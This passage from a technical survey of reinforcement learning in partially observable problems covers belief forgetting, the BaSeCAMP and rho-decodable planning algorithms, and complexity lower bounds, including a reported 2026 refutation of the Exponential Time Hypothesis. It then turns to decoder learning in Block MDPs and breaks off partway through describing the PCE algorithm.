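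$$D(\mathbb{O} b \,\|\, \mathbb{O} \hat b) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \|\mathbb{O} b - \mathbb{O} \hat b\|_1^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \gamma^2 \|b - \hat b\|_1^2.$$

So while the beliefs are far apart, each observation reduces the divergence, which is finite, by at least a certain amount on average. For the two observers of the tiger, the divergence starts at 4.50 if the first observer's belief is correct. The first growl reduces it by 1.15 on average, and the inequality guarantees an average reduction of at least 0.94.

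This argument shows that the expected distance can't stay above $\eta$ for more than $2\ln(1/\phi)/(\gamma^2\eta^2)$ steps. The theorem needs a sharper estimate, in which the expected reduction is roughly proportional to the remaining divergence, to replace the factor $1/\eta^2$ with a logarithm. The choice of distance matters because a condition on Euclidean distance alone allows problems in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to $S$.

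### Planning with a window as the state

If the last $L$ actions and observations almost determine the belief, they can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. Write $z_h$ for this window. After action $a_h$, the new MDP adds the latest action and observation to the window and drops the oldest. The probability that the next observation is $o$ is

$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{O}_{h+1}(o \mid s') \sum_s \mathbb{T}_h(s' \mid s, a_h)\, \hat b_h(s),$$

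where $\hat b_h$ comes from running the filter on $z_h$, starting from the uniform belief. The exact prediction uses $b_h$ in the same formula, so the expected error in each prediction is at most $\eta$.

The errors add up over $H$ steps, and each can reduce the total reward by at most $H$. Choosing $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon/H^2$ therefore keeps the total loss below $\varepsilon$, and the window remains logarithmic in $S$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The MDP has $(OA)^L$ states, and dynamic programming solves it in time polynomial in that number. Since $L$ is logarithmic for a fixed $\gamma$, the total time is quasipolynomial.

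Tiger has two signals and three actions, so a window of ten steps has $6^{10}$ possible contents, or about 60 million. An episode of 1,000 steps has $6^{1000}$ possible histories, a number with 779 digits.

The method avoids the fine grid over beliefs that makes naive planning exponential in $S$. Golowich and colleagues note that even in observable problems, no small set of beliefs comes close to every belief that can occur. But the beliefs computed from windows form a set of quasipolynomial size that comes close, on average, to the beliefs that occur under any policy. This is enough because rare failures have little effect on the expected reward.

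Full Tiger shows that $\gamma$-observability isn't necessary for forgetting. The four-state version has $\gamma = 0$, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But opening a door resets the tiger's position, and the belief returns to 50:50 whatever the agent knew before. Under the optimal policy, the agent then listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. The chance that this takes more than ten growls is $(2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15)^5$, or about one in 1,000, so a window slightly longer than ten steps nearly always contains all the history the policy uses.

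### Learning the window MDP

A learner doesn't know the transition probabilities of the window MDP, but it can estimate them by counting because it sees the windows. The difficulty is to gather data from every hidden state that matters without seeing the states. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues, BaSeCAMP (barycentric spanner policy cover with approximate MDP), works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary exploratory policy for each step $h$.
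2. For each $h$, follow its exploratory policy until about $L$ steps before $h$, then act at random. Record the window at step $h$, the next action and the next observation.
3. Build an estimated MDP from the observed frequencies. If a window and action have too few samples, make them lead to a dead end without reward.
4. For each step, use the estimated MDP to find new policies that produce as wide a range of observation distributions as possible, and mix them into the exploratory policies.
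5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a number of times of order $SH$.
6. Compute the best policy in each of the estimated MDPs, try each one in the real problem, and output the one with the highest average reward.

The agent acts randomly in step 2 because actions chosen in response to observations from before the window would carry information about the older history and bias the counts. With random actions, the counts depend on the past only through the distribution of hidden states at the start of the window. If that distribution is uniform, the counts come from unbiased samples of the window MDP. The distribution doesn't have to be exactly uniform, but the exploratory policy must reach each state with non-negligible probability, for the same reason that the guess $\mathcal{D}$ must not rule out a likely state.

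**How it explores.** An agent can see every possible observation without reaching every state. Suppose state 1 produces the signals $x$ and $y$ with probability 0.5 each, and state 2 produces them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. One policy always stays in state 1, and another reaches state 2 in 10% of episodes. Both policies produce both signals, but the second gives the distribution $(0.53, 0.47)$, which isn't a multiple of the first policy's $(0.5, 0.5)$. The difference can only come from a different mix of states.

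BaSeCAMP uses such differences through a barycentric spanner, a set of $O$ policies whose observation distributions can be combined, with coefficients between −2 and 2, to give the observation distribution of any other policy. Because the emission matrix has a left inverse, the same coefficients also give that policy's distribution over hidden states. So if some policy reaches a state with probability $p$, the probabilities that the $O$ chosen policies reach it add up to at least $p/2$, and an equal mixture of them reaches it with probability at least $p/(2O)$. The algorithm never computes the inverse or learns which state it has reached.

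This calculation assumes exact observation distributions. The algorithm has only estimates, for which the corresponding guarantee is $p/(4O^2)$. To find the spanner, it assigns artificial rewards to the observations and uses dynamic programming to find the policy that maximizes reward in the estimated MDP. It does this about $O^2 \log O$ times for each step of the episode.

BaSeCAMP updates its data for all steps of the MDP in every round. A simpler algorithm would learn the first steps, use them to explore the next ones, and continue to the end without going back. But it could miss a state that is hard to reach, and the resulting errors could grow exponentially from one step to the next.

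Each round makes progress as long as some policy can reach an underexplored state with substantial probability. To prove this, Golowich and colleagues compare the estimated MDP with an altered version of the real problem in which underexplored states lead to a dead end. If a policy can reach an underexplored state, the estimated MDP also contains a route to it, even though its other predictions may be wrong. The new exploratory policy follows such a route. If it doesn't reach its target, it must have passed through another underexplored state on the way, so it reaches an underexplored state in either case. There are only $SH$ combinations of state and step to explore, so after slightly more than $SH$ rounds, at least one estimated MDP is accurate enough.

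### Fewer episodes or less computing

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, BaSeCAMP finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, and both the number of episodes and the computing time are at most

$$(OA)^{CL} \log(1/\delta), \qquad L = \min\left\{ \frac{\log(HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma))}{\gamma^4},\; \frac{\log^2(HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma))}{\gamma^2} \right\}.$$

With the first expression for $L$, the main factor equals $HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma)$ raised to the power $C \log(OA)/\gamma^4$. Therefore, if $O$, $A$ and $\gamma$ are fixed, the bound is polynomial in the number of steps. It becomes quasipolynomial when the numbers of observations and actions grow too.

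| | Optimistic maximum likelihood | BaSeCAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | $\alpha$-weakly revealing | $\gamma$-observable |
| Exploration | Follows the best policy of the most favourable plausible model | Follows policies with widely differing observation distributions |
| Episodes | Polynomial | Quasipolynomial |
| Computing time | No efficient method known for the optimistic search | Quasipolynomial |
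| Dependence on the strength of the signals | Polynomial in $1/\alpha$ | $1/\gamma^2$ or $1/\gamma^4$ in the exponent |

The last row makes a large difference when observations are weak. For a problem with two states, two observations, three actions and twenty steps, with $\varepsilon$ and the unknown constant $C$ set to 1, the formula gives a window of about 20 steps at 85% accuracy, which covers the whole episode. At 65% accuracy, it gives about 350 steps. The same drop in accuracy multiplies the bound for optimistic maximum likelihood by about 30.

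So for short episodes, BaSeCAMP's guarantee is no better than treating every history as a separate state. For longer episodes it is better. With 1,000 steps and 85% accuracy, the window has about 36 steps and $(OA)^L$ is around $10^{28}$, which is still far too large for any computer but vastly smaller than $6^{1000}$. The theorem is important because its algorithm doesn't need the oracle. Every operation is a count, a dynamic program or a simple search, and the bound includes its running time.

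Under a standard complexity conjecture, even planning in observable problems takes quasipolynomial time, so no algorithm can learn them in polynomial time. This limit applies to computing time, not data. Golowich and colleagues consider it plausible that an algorithm could run in quasipolynomial time with only polynomially many episodes, but they leave the question open.

### Forgetting through random transitions

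Beliefs can also converge because the state changes at random. Suppose the two observers hear nothing, but at every step the tiger picks a door at random with probability $q$ and otherwise stays where it is. Each step multiplies the difference between their beliefs by $1 - q$. With $q = 0.5$, beliefs that start at 0.99 and 0.01 differ by less than 0.001 after ten steps, and both are close to 0.5. Here the observers agree because their old information has become useless, whereas growls make them agree by revealing where the tiger is.

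Boyen and Koller used this effect in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (1998). An exact belief about a system with many variables can be too large to store, so they replaced it with a simpler approximation at every step. Random transitions shrink the errors from earlier approximations and keep them from accumulating.

If the agent also receives observations, these can temporarily increase the difference between beliefs. A condition due to McDonald and Yüksel weighs the two effects against each other. Define the overlap of two distributions as the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let $\delta_T$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\delta_O$ the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The filter forgets its starting belief exponentially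 fast if

$$(1 - \delta_T)(2 - \delta_O) < 1.$$

The first factor is the largest fraction of the distance between two beliefs that can remain after a transition. The second is the most that an observation can multiply that distance by, on average. It has two parts because the Bayes filter first reweights the states, which preserves the distance on average, and then divides by the probability of the observation. The two beliefs give different values for that probability, so the division can add up to $1 - \delta_O$ times the original distance.

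For listening in Tiger at 85% accuracy, $\delta_O$ is 0.3, so the second factor is 1.7. The condition holds if the tiger picks a door at random with probability $q$ above 0.41. It fails when the tiger stays still, although the growls alone then cause old history to be forgotten. If the growls are coin flips, the second factor is 1 and any positive $q$ is enough, although $\gamma$ is 0. The two conditions cover different problems, and less informative observations make the mixing condition easier to satisfy.

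Mixing also excludes the combination lock, where $\delta_T$ is 0 because the correct action never leads from the on-track and failed states to the same next state. More generally, a mixing condition that applies to every action excludes problems in which a mistake can't be undone.

### Policy methods with a finite history

Practitioners have long given agents their last few observations as input and trained them with methods designed for MDPs. Forgetting provides a way to prove that this can work. Kara and Yüksel turned the POMDP into an MDP whose states are finite windows of history. They learned its values by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each combination of window and action and adjusts it after each step. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025) say in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* that this analysis assumes the process is ergodic, meaning roughly that it keeps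 returning to all its states, and guarantees convergence only in the long run. Their own method alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy, and has guarantees after a finite number of steps.

These papers use an infinite horizon with a discount factor $\lambda < 1$, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\lambda^t$ times as much as an immediate one. If the belief from the window is within $\eta$ of the exact belief, the estimate of the immediate reward is off by at most order $\eta$ for rewards of size 1. The predicted probabilities of the next observations are off by a similar amount, and each such error can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to $1/(1-\lambda)$. Added up over time, this gives an error of order

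$$\frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 in the belief could cause a loss of about 10 units out of a possible 100. Kara and Yüksel's bound has this quadratic form and limits only the average error. Anjarlekar and colleagues prove a tighter bound that holds for every starting history. In both cases $\eta$ falls exponentially with the length of the window.

Learning from real data introduces a further error. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a window as the next reward plus $\lambda$ times the current estimate for the next window. In a POMDP, unlike in an MDP, the next window can depend on what happened before the present window, as well as on the present window and the action. The samples therefore come from a different process than the one TD learning is meant to evaluate.

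Cayci, He and Srikant deal with this by adding up $m$ actual rewards before using an estimate. This multiplies the estimate's weight by $\lambda^m$, which is 0.35 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and $m = 10$, but each update takes more computation. Anjarlekar and colleagues show that ordinary one-step TD-learning is good enough, because forgetting also limits the influence of events before the window. The method also works with linear function approximation, which estimates values from a chosen list of features, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each of the $(OA)^L$ windows. The result then depends on how well the features can represent the values, too.

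These bounds assume more than forgetting on average. Anjarlekar and colleagues require that, for every action and every observation, one step of the filter shrinks the total variation distance between any two beliefs by at least a fixed percentage. This condition fails if the tiger always stays behind the same door, because a single growl can move beliefs of 0.99 and 0.5 further apart. When listening is 85% accurate, it satisfies the condition only if the tiger's door is re-picked at random with a probability of at least about 0.38 at every step. The guarantee therefore covers agents in a constantly changing environment, but not agents that gradually work out a fixed fact from noisy evidence.

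## Observations that identify the state with a fixed probability, and the limits on planning time

Planning can be fast even when the agent may need its whole history. Dobson and colleagues gave an algorithm for such problems that works as long as each observation lets the agent guess the hidden state with a fixed probability of being right.

### ρ-decodability

A decoder is a rule that turns a single observation into a guess about the state. The rule may be random, so let $D(s \mid o)$ be the probability that it guesses $s$ after observation $o$. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable, for a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, if every step has a decoder for which

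$$\sum_{o} \mathbb{O}_h(o \mid s)\, D(s \mid o) \ge \rho \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The decoder has to succeed with probability $\rho$ in every state, not just on average. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, a decoder that always guesses left is correct half the time, but never when the tiger is on the right, so its $\rho$ is 0.

With listening only, the decoder guesses the side of the growl, which gives $\rho = 0.85$. In the four-state Tiger, it has to guess among four states from only two signals. After hearing left, let the decoder guess the left real-growl state with probability $a$ and each of the coin-flip states with probability $c$, where $a + 2c = 1$. After hearing right, it does the same with left and right swapped. It then succeeds with probability $0.85a$ in the real-growl states and $c$ in the coin-flip states. The smaller of these probabilities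 is largest when they are equal, at $a \approx 0.37$ and $c \approx 0.315$, so $\rho \approx 0.31$.

No other decoder does better. Suppose each real-growl state occurs with probability 0.185 and each coin-flip state with probability 0.315. The best guess is then right only 31.5% of the time, so no decoder can succeed more often than that in every state.

Solving a linear programme gives the best decoder in polynomial time. The programme maximises $\rho$ subject to the inequalities above, with the probabilities of the guesses after each observation adding up to 1.

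Guessing uniformly at random succeeds with probability $1/S$, so every POMDP is at least $1/S$-decodable. The value of $\rho$ is at most $O/S$, because the guess probabilities after each observation sum to 1 over the states. The condition therefore allows overcomplete problems, but $\rho$ is small if there are many more states than observations.

### Planning without forgetting

Given a known $\rho$-decodable model, the algorithm of Dobson and colleagues finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the input, multiplied by

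$$\left(\frac{C_1 A O S H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. For a fixed $\rho$, this is quasipolynomial. The algorithm and its proof work like this:

1. At every step, the agent runs the decoder and treats the guess as part of the observation. The guess adds no information, since it depends only on the observation.
2. The proof imagines a hidden coin that comes up heads with probability $\rho/2$ at each step, whatever the state and the history. On heads, the guess is certainly right. Such a coin is possible because the decoder succeeds with probability at least $\rho$ in every state, so enough of its successes can be labelled "heads". The agent never sees the coin.
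3. A given run of $L$ steps has no heads with probability $(1 - \rho/2)^L$. If $L = (2/\rho) \ln(4H^2/\varepsilon)$, the planner can ignore the possibility of such a run and lose at most $\varepsilon/4$.
4. If the agent knew that the last heads came $q$ steps ago, it would know the state at that time. It could then work out the current belief from the actions and observations since. It doesn't know $q$, so it keeps a probability $w_q$ for each possible value. The true belief is the average of the corresponding beliefs, weighted by the $w_q$.
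5. The agent can update these weights using only the last $L$ steps and the old weights. The planner rounds the weights to a grid and runs dynamic programming over all combinations of window and rounded weights.

History that has left the window can still matter because it affects the weights. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 3 of the combination lock with a known secret. The mistake soon leaves the window, and the blank observations never show it. But from then on every guess of "on track" is wrong, so it can't have come with heads, and the Bayes filter gives that guess zero weight. Apart from rounding errors, the weights reflect the mistake until the end of the episode.

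For listening at 85% accuracy with 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, $L$ is 36. At 51% accuracy, $L$ rises only to 60, whereas the factor $1/\gamma^4$ in the window length for $\gamma$-observable problems rises from about 4 to over 6 million. The algorithm would still be a poor choice here, because even at 85% accuracy the count of windows and rounded weights exceeds $10^{300}$. A belief about two states is a single number, so a grid of a few million points covers it well enough. The theorem is useful for problems with many states, where a grid over beliefs would need exponentially many points.

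The older, window-based planner still scales better with the number of steps $H$ in $\gamma$-observable problems with few actions and observations. Its running time is polynomial in $H$, while the new planner's has $H$ in both the base and the exponent. If all the sizes are at most $K$ and the constants are fixed, both planners store on the order of $(\log K)^2$ bits while acting. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether less memory would be enough.

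### How it relates to the other conditions

Dobson and colleagues prove that a $\gamma$-observable problem is $\gamma^2/9$-decodable. If the observations keep at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the Euclidean distance between any two beliefs, the problem is $\alpha^2/6$-decodable. If each observation can come from at most $m$ states, guessing uniformly among those states gives $\rho \ge 1/m$.

The first two proofs build the decoder from scores, which resemble the value link functions of Uehara and colleagues. Each state $s$ has a score $g_s(o)$ for every observation $o$. On average, the true state's score is 1 and every other state's score is 0. The decoder guesses $s$ with probability proportional to $g_s(o)^2$. If the squared scores for each observation add up to at most $M$, the guess is right with probability at least $1/M$ in every state, because the average of a square is at least the square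 of the average.

For listening at 85% accuracy, a growl on the left gives scores of 1.21 for left and −0.21 for right. Their squares sum to 1.52, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.66. The decoder's actual rate is 0.83, just below the best possible 0.85. Weaker signals give larger scores and a lower guarantee. At 51% accuracy the guarantee is only 0.0008, although a coin flip would be right half the time.

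| Problem | Best $\gamma$ | Best $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Listening, 85% accuracy | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Listening, 51% accuracy | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Combination lock | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four-state Tiger | 0 | 0.31 |

The best $\gamma$, unlike the best $\rho$, is NP-hard to compute. Dobson and colleagues prove this by turning a graph into an emission matrix with one hidden state per vertex. They give every edge an arbitrary direction. At each step, the environment picks a random edge and shows it with a sign. The sign is plus if the hidden vertex is at one end of the edge, minus if it is at the other, and decided by a coin flip if the vertex isn't on the edge.

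We can split the vertices into two groups and compare the uniform beliefs over each. Edges inside a group produce plus and minus equally often under both beliefs, so only edges between the groups help distinguish the beliefs. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on the split with the fewest crossing edges relative to the number of vertex pairs it separates. Finding that split, known as the sparsest cut, is NP-hard.

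**Slow forgetting.** Forgetting is too slow to rely on in a family of problems with $2n$ states, split into two groups of $n$. At every step, the state moves to a random member of its own group. Half of the observations narrow the state down to two possibilities, one in each group. The rest show one of two symbols, whose frequencies differ very slightly between the groups. With 10,000 states per group, the first symbol makes up 50.25% of these observations in one group and 49.75% in the other.

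The pairs come from a special kind of graph that keeps the Euclidean constant above 0.069 for every $n$. But to tell the groups apart, the agent must detect the small bias in the symbols, which takes a number of steps proportional to $S$. An agent that starts unsure of the group will disagree for that long with one that knows it, so a logarithmic window isn't enough. Decoding is easier, because when an observation leaves two possible states, the agent can pick one at random, so $\rho$ is at least 1/4 however many states there are.

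### Why it does not make learning efficient

The lock is $1/2$-decodable, as the table shows, because it has only two states and a coin flip identifies the current state half the time, even when every observation is blank. An agent that doesn't know the secret still needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes, so no bound on the number of episodes that is polynomial, or even quasipolynomial, in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\rho$ can hold for all decodable problems.

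The planner can use such weak observations because it considers each possible past state and uses the known transition probabilities to work out what would have happened since. A learner doesn't have those probabilities, which contain the secret in the lock.

The lock is a borderline case. If $\rho$ is above 1/2, the condition does make learning efficient, because it then implies $\gamma$-observability. Let $x$ be the difference between two beliefs. Applying the decoder to the two observation distributions can't increase their $\ell_1$ distance. Each state's entry in $x$ keeps at least a fraction $\rho$ of its size, and at most $1 - \rho$ of it moves to other states, where it may cancel other entries. Hence

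$$\|\mathbb{O}_h x\|_1 \;\ge\; \|D\, \mathbb{O}_h x\|_1 \;\ge\; \bigl(\rho - (1-\rho)\bigr) \|x\|_1 = (2\rho - 1)\, \|x\|_1.$$

So $\gamma$ is at least $2\rho - 1$. When listening is 85% accurate, this bound is 0.7, which is the exact value of $\gamma$. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues then learns the problem with quasipolynomial data and time. The same inequality gives a weakly revealing constant of at least $(2\rho-1)/\sqrt{O}$, so optimistic maximum likelihood needs only polynomially many episodes.

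### Exact planning when the agent sometimes sees the state

Exact planning can remain hard even when observations are far more informative than this. In an intermittently observable MDP, the agent sees the true state with a fixed probability $\lambda$ at each step and otherwise sees a blank. Both $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are then at least $\lambda$. In a revealing POMDP, as complexity theorists use the term, each state has its own symbol, which the agent observes with positive probability in that state, but the other observations can also carry partial information. This differs from the weakly revealing condition, which doesn't require any observation to identify the state.

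In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value over a fixed number of steps is NP-complete for intermittently observable MDPs and PSPACE-hard for revealing POMDPs.

The hardness proofs start from known encodings of logic puzzles in which rewards are never positive and a total of 0 is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. Bovy and colleagues let the agent see the state with probability 1/2 at each step. The agent may still never see the state, in which case it faces the original puzzle. If the puzzle has a solution, the agent can play it and get 0. Otherwise, the agent risks a penalty, so its expected reward is below 0.

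The two classes differ in what the agent observes between sightings of the state. If it sees only blanks, its best action depends only on the last state it saw, when it saw it, and the current time. A table of about $SH^2$ entries can then describe an optimal policy, and a computer can check its value in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. If the agent receives other signals between sightings, the policy may need a different action for every sequence of signals, so a table this short may not exist.

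Approximate planning avoids this hardness because the difficult case, in which the state is never seen, is rare. Over $H = 100$ steps, its probability is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, so an approximate planner can take any actions in the case that an exact planner has to get right. For an accuracy of 0.01, the approximate planner only has to plan for runs of up to about 20 blanks, because ignoring longer runs adds an error of at most $H^2/2^{20}$, which is just under 0.01.

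Bovy and colleagues also considered an agent that faces several possible models and wants to do as well as possible in the worst of them. In this setting, uncertainty about the probability of seeing the state is enough to make exact planning PSPACE-complete.

Over an infinite horizon, algorithms can no longer safely ignore rare events. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, study the best long-run average reward. No algorithm can approximate it for general POMDPs. For revealing POMDPs, they give an exponential-time algorithm and prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, approximating the value to within any fixed error below 1/2 is still EXPTIME-hard.

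The lower bound is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether an agent can avoid unsafe states forever with probability 1. The reduction adds random restarts and random transitions that reveal the state. Safe states give a reward of 1, while unsafe states give 0 and have no exit. If the agent can stay safe, the long-run average reward is 1. Otherwise, repeated restarts make failure certain, and the average is 0. Even a rough approximation of the average would therefore distinguish the two cases. Because EXPTIME is known to be larger than P, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption.

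The positive result applies to systems with unreliable sensors that report either the exact value or nothing, an example Asadi and colleagues give. The result covers problems in which the long-run reward depends on where the agent starts.

### The planning lower bound after October 2026

For a fixed number of steps, both the window-based planner and the new one plan approximately in quasipolynomial time. In their paper on planning, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi also gave evidence that this is close to the best possible. Let $K$ be the largest of $H$, $S$, $A$ and $O$. They constructed $\gamma$-observable problems with a constant $\gamma$ that no algorithm can solve to an accuracy of 0.1 in time $K^{o(\log K)}$, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. A constant $\gamma$ implies a constant $\rho$, so the same bound applies to decodable problems.

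The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three terms in each clause. Trying every assignment of $n$ variables takes time of order $2^n$. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c > 0$.

OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. According to the theory blog Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

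$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

and a proof in the proof checker Lean covers a slightly weaker bound that still contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a second algorithm, also with a Lean proof, which one of the company's research models found without human input.

The planning lower bound has lost its support because it relied on a false hypothesis, but it could still be true, and nobody has found a faster planner. Computational Complexity makes the same point about the many other results that relied on the hypothesis.

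The old bound limits how large the planning problems in the construction can be. Since $K^{\log K} = 2^{(\log K)^2}$, a lower bound of $2^{cn}$ for 3-SAT translates into $K^{\Omega(\log K)}$ for planning only if a formula with $n$ variables becomes a planning problem with $(\log K)^2$ of order at most $n$, so $\log K$ is of order at most $\sqrt{n}$. A formula with 10,000 variables would become a planning problem with $K$ at most around $2^{100}$, up to the constant in the exponent.

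A planner that runs in polynomial time $K^{c}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$, so polynomial-time planning is impossible if no algorithm solves 3-SAT that fast. The new algorithm is far slower. For a million variables, ignoring the unknown constants, its exponent is about 970,000, while $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000.

The same substitution turns stronger assumptions into stronger bounds. With $k = \log K$:

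| If 3-SAT needs time | then planning needs time |
|---|---|
| $2^{\Omega(n)}$ (refuted) | $K^{\Omega(k)}$ |
| $2^{\Omega(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ | $K^{\Omega(k \log\log k/\sqrt{\log k})}$ |
| $2^{\Omega(n^{0.9})}$ | $K^{\Omega(k^{0.8})}$ |
| more than $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ | more than any polynomial in $K$ |

If OpenAI's running time turns out to be the best possible, the limit on planning is thus only slightly lower than before.

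These assumptions should cover only formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to $n$, because the size of the planning problem can also depend on the number of clauses. This restriction made no difference under the old hypothesis, since a subexponential-time procedure can break any 3-SAT formula into such sparse formulas. That procedure takes longer than $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$, so the weaker assumption has to include the restriction.

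The more familiar assumption that P differs from NP is unlikely to be enough. For constant $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, approximate planning has a quasipolynomial algorithm. If the problem were NP-hard in the usual sense, every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial algorithm too, which would be a far bigger advance than the new planning algorithm.

The refutation also has no effect on formulas of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

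The limit on learning time changes too, because a fast learning algorithm gives a fast planning algorithm. Ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm that learns all $\gamma$-observable problems now requires assuming that 3-SAT can't be solved in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$.

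## Hidden states that can be read exactly from recent observations

A Block MDP is a POMDP in which no two hidden states share an observation. A single observation therefore identifies the state, so $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and the agent needs no memory. Learning is still difficult because the agent doesn't know which observations belong to which state. If the observations are camera images, it may never see the same one twice.

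### Decoders and the number of images

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, state the condition as

$$\operatorname{supp} \mathbb{O}_h(\cdot \mid s) \cap \operatorname{supp} \mathbb{O}_h(\cdot \mid s') = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } s \ne s',$$

where the support is the set of observations that a state can produce. It follows that some function $\phi^\star$, the decoder, maps every observation to its state. An agent that knew $\phi^\star$ could treat the problem as an ordinary MDP with $S$ states. Instead, it has a class $\Phi$ of candidate decoders that contains $\phi^\star$, such as all neural networks of a certain shape.

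The bounds for weakly revealing problems are of little use here because $\alpha$ shrinks as the number of images grows, even though $\gamma$ is 1, as in the earlier example with two sets of 5,000 pictures. With a million images for each of two states, $\alpha$ is 0.001, and the bound for optimistic maximum likelihood contains the factors $\alpha^{-4} = 10^{12}$ and $O^3 = 8 \times 10^{18}$.

Bounds for Block MDPs contain $\log|\Phi|$, where $\Phi$ is the set of candidate decoders, in place of the number of images, for the same reason as in supervised learning. Suppose someone labelled random images with their states, and every wrong decoder mislabelled at least 1% of images. A wrong decoder would match all $n$ labels with probability at most $0.99^n$. With a million candidates, about 2,060 labelled images would leave less than one chance in 1,000 that any wrong decoder matched every label.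 With a million times as many candidates, about 3,440 would be enough, regardless of the number of possible images.

However, prior knowledge has to narrow the class. If $\Phi$ includes every way of dividing two million images between two states, $\log|\Phi|$ is about 1.4 million, which brings back the dependence on the number of images.

An agent that sees the same observations many times does not need such a class. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the regret of a method that clusters observations into hidden states. Clustering errors bias the agent's value estimates, which makes exploration harder.

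### From Bellman rank to learned decoders

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the labels, so the agent needs some other signal that depends on the image only through the state. Jiang and colleagues used rewards for this in 2017. A candidate value function $f$ predicts the future reward from each observation. Its Bellman error at step $h$ is the average gap between that prediction and the next reward plus the prediction one step later. If policy $\pi$ brought the agent to step $h$, the error in a Block MDP is

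$$\mathcal{E}_h(\pi, f) = \sum_{s} \mathbb{P}^\pi(s_h = s)\; e_f(s),$$

where $e_f(s)$ is the average gap in state $s$. This is an inner product of two vectors with $S$ entries, one determined by the policy and the other by the value function. The Bellman rank is the smallest number of entries for which such a factorisation exists, so here it is at most $S$.

Their algorithm, OLIVE, follows the policy of the value function that predicts the most reward, then discards all functions with a large error on the resulting data. As in the proof for weakly revealing problems, the small number of dimensions limits how often new errors can appear. But OLIVE has to search for functions that satisfy the constraints at every time step at once. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) cites a proof that OLIVE can't run in polynomial time even in fully observed problems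 with few states.

Later algorithms learn a decoder explicitly and work forward through the episode. They learn to tell the states at one step apart, find policies that reach each of them, and use those policies to gather data about the next step. Du and colleagues (2019) needed restrictive assumptions on the transitions. HOMER, by Misra and colleagues (2020), needed only reachability, meaning that for every state some policy reaches it with probability at least $\eta$. BRIEE (2022) dropped reachability at the price of a worse dependence on $\varepsilon$. Mhammedi and colleagues' own algorithm, MusIK, was the first to combine practical computation with the best rate in $\varepsilon$ and no reachability assumption. It learns by predicting the agent's own action from the current observation and a later one. Their comparison gives these bounds:

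| Algorithm | Order of the number of episodes | Practical computation |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | $A^2H^3S^3 \log\lvert\Phi\rvert / \varepsilon^2$ | No |
| HOMER | $AHS^6(S^2A^3 + \log\lvert\Phi\rvert) / \min(\varepsilon^2, \eta^3)$ | Yes |
| BRIEE | $A^{14}H^9S^8 \log\lvert\Phi\rvert / \varepsilon^4$ | Yes |
| MusIK | $A^2H^4S^{10}(AS^3 + \log\lvert\Phi\rvert) / \varepsilon^2$ | Yes |

"Practical" here means that the algorithm calls only subroutines that deep learning could plausibly replace. The bounds are far too large to be practical. With four states, three actions, twenty steps and a million decoders, the expression in MusIK's bound is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ even for $\varepsilon = 1$.

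### How an agent can label its own data

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) simplifies HOMER and removes its reachability assumption. Its algorithm, PCE, produces a set of policies called a policy cover. For every state and step, the cover includes a policy that reaches that state at that step with nearly the highest possible probability. The agent can then use data from these policies to optimise any reward.

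PCE relies on an oracle for two-context regression. The oracle receives pairs of observations, each with a label of 0 or 1 whose probability depends only on the two hidden states, and returns an accurate predictor of the label. In practice, a neural network would take its place. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with policies that reach the states at step $h$. For the first step, random actions are enough.
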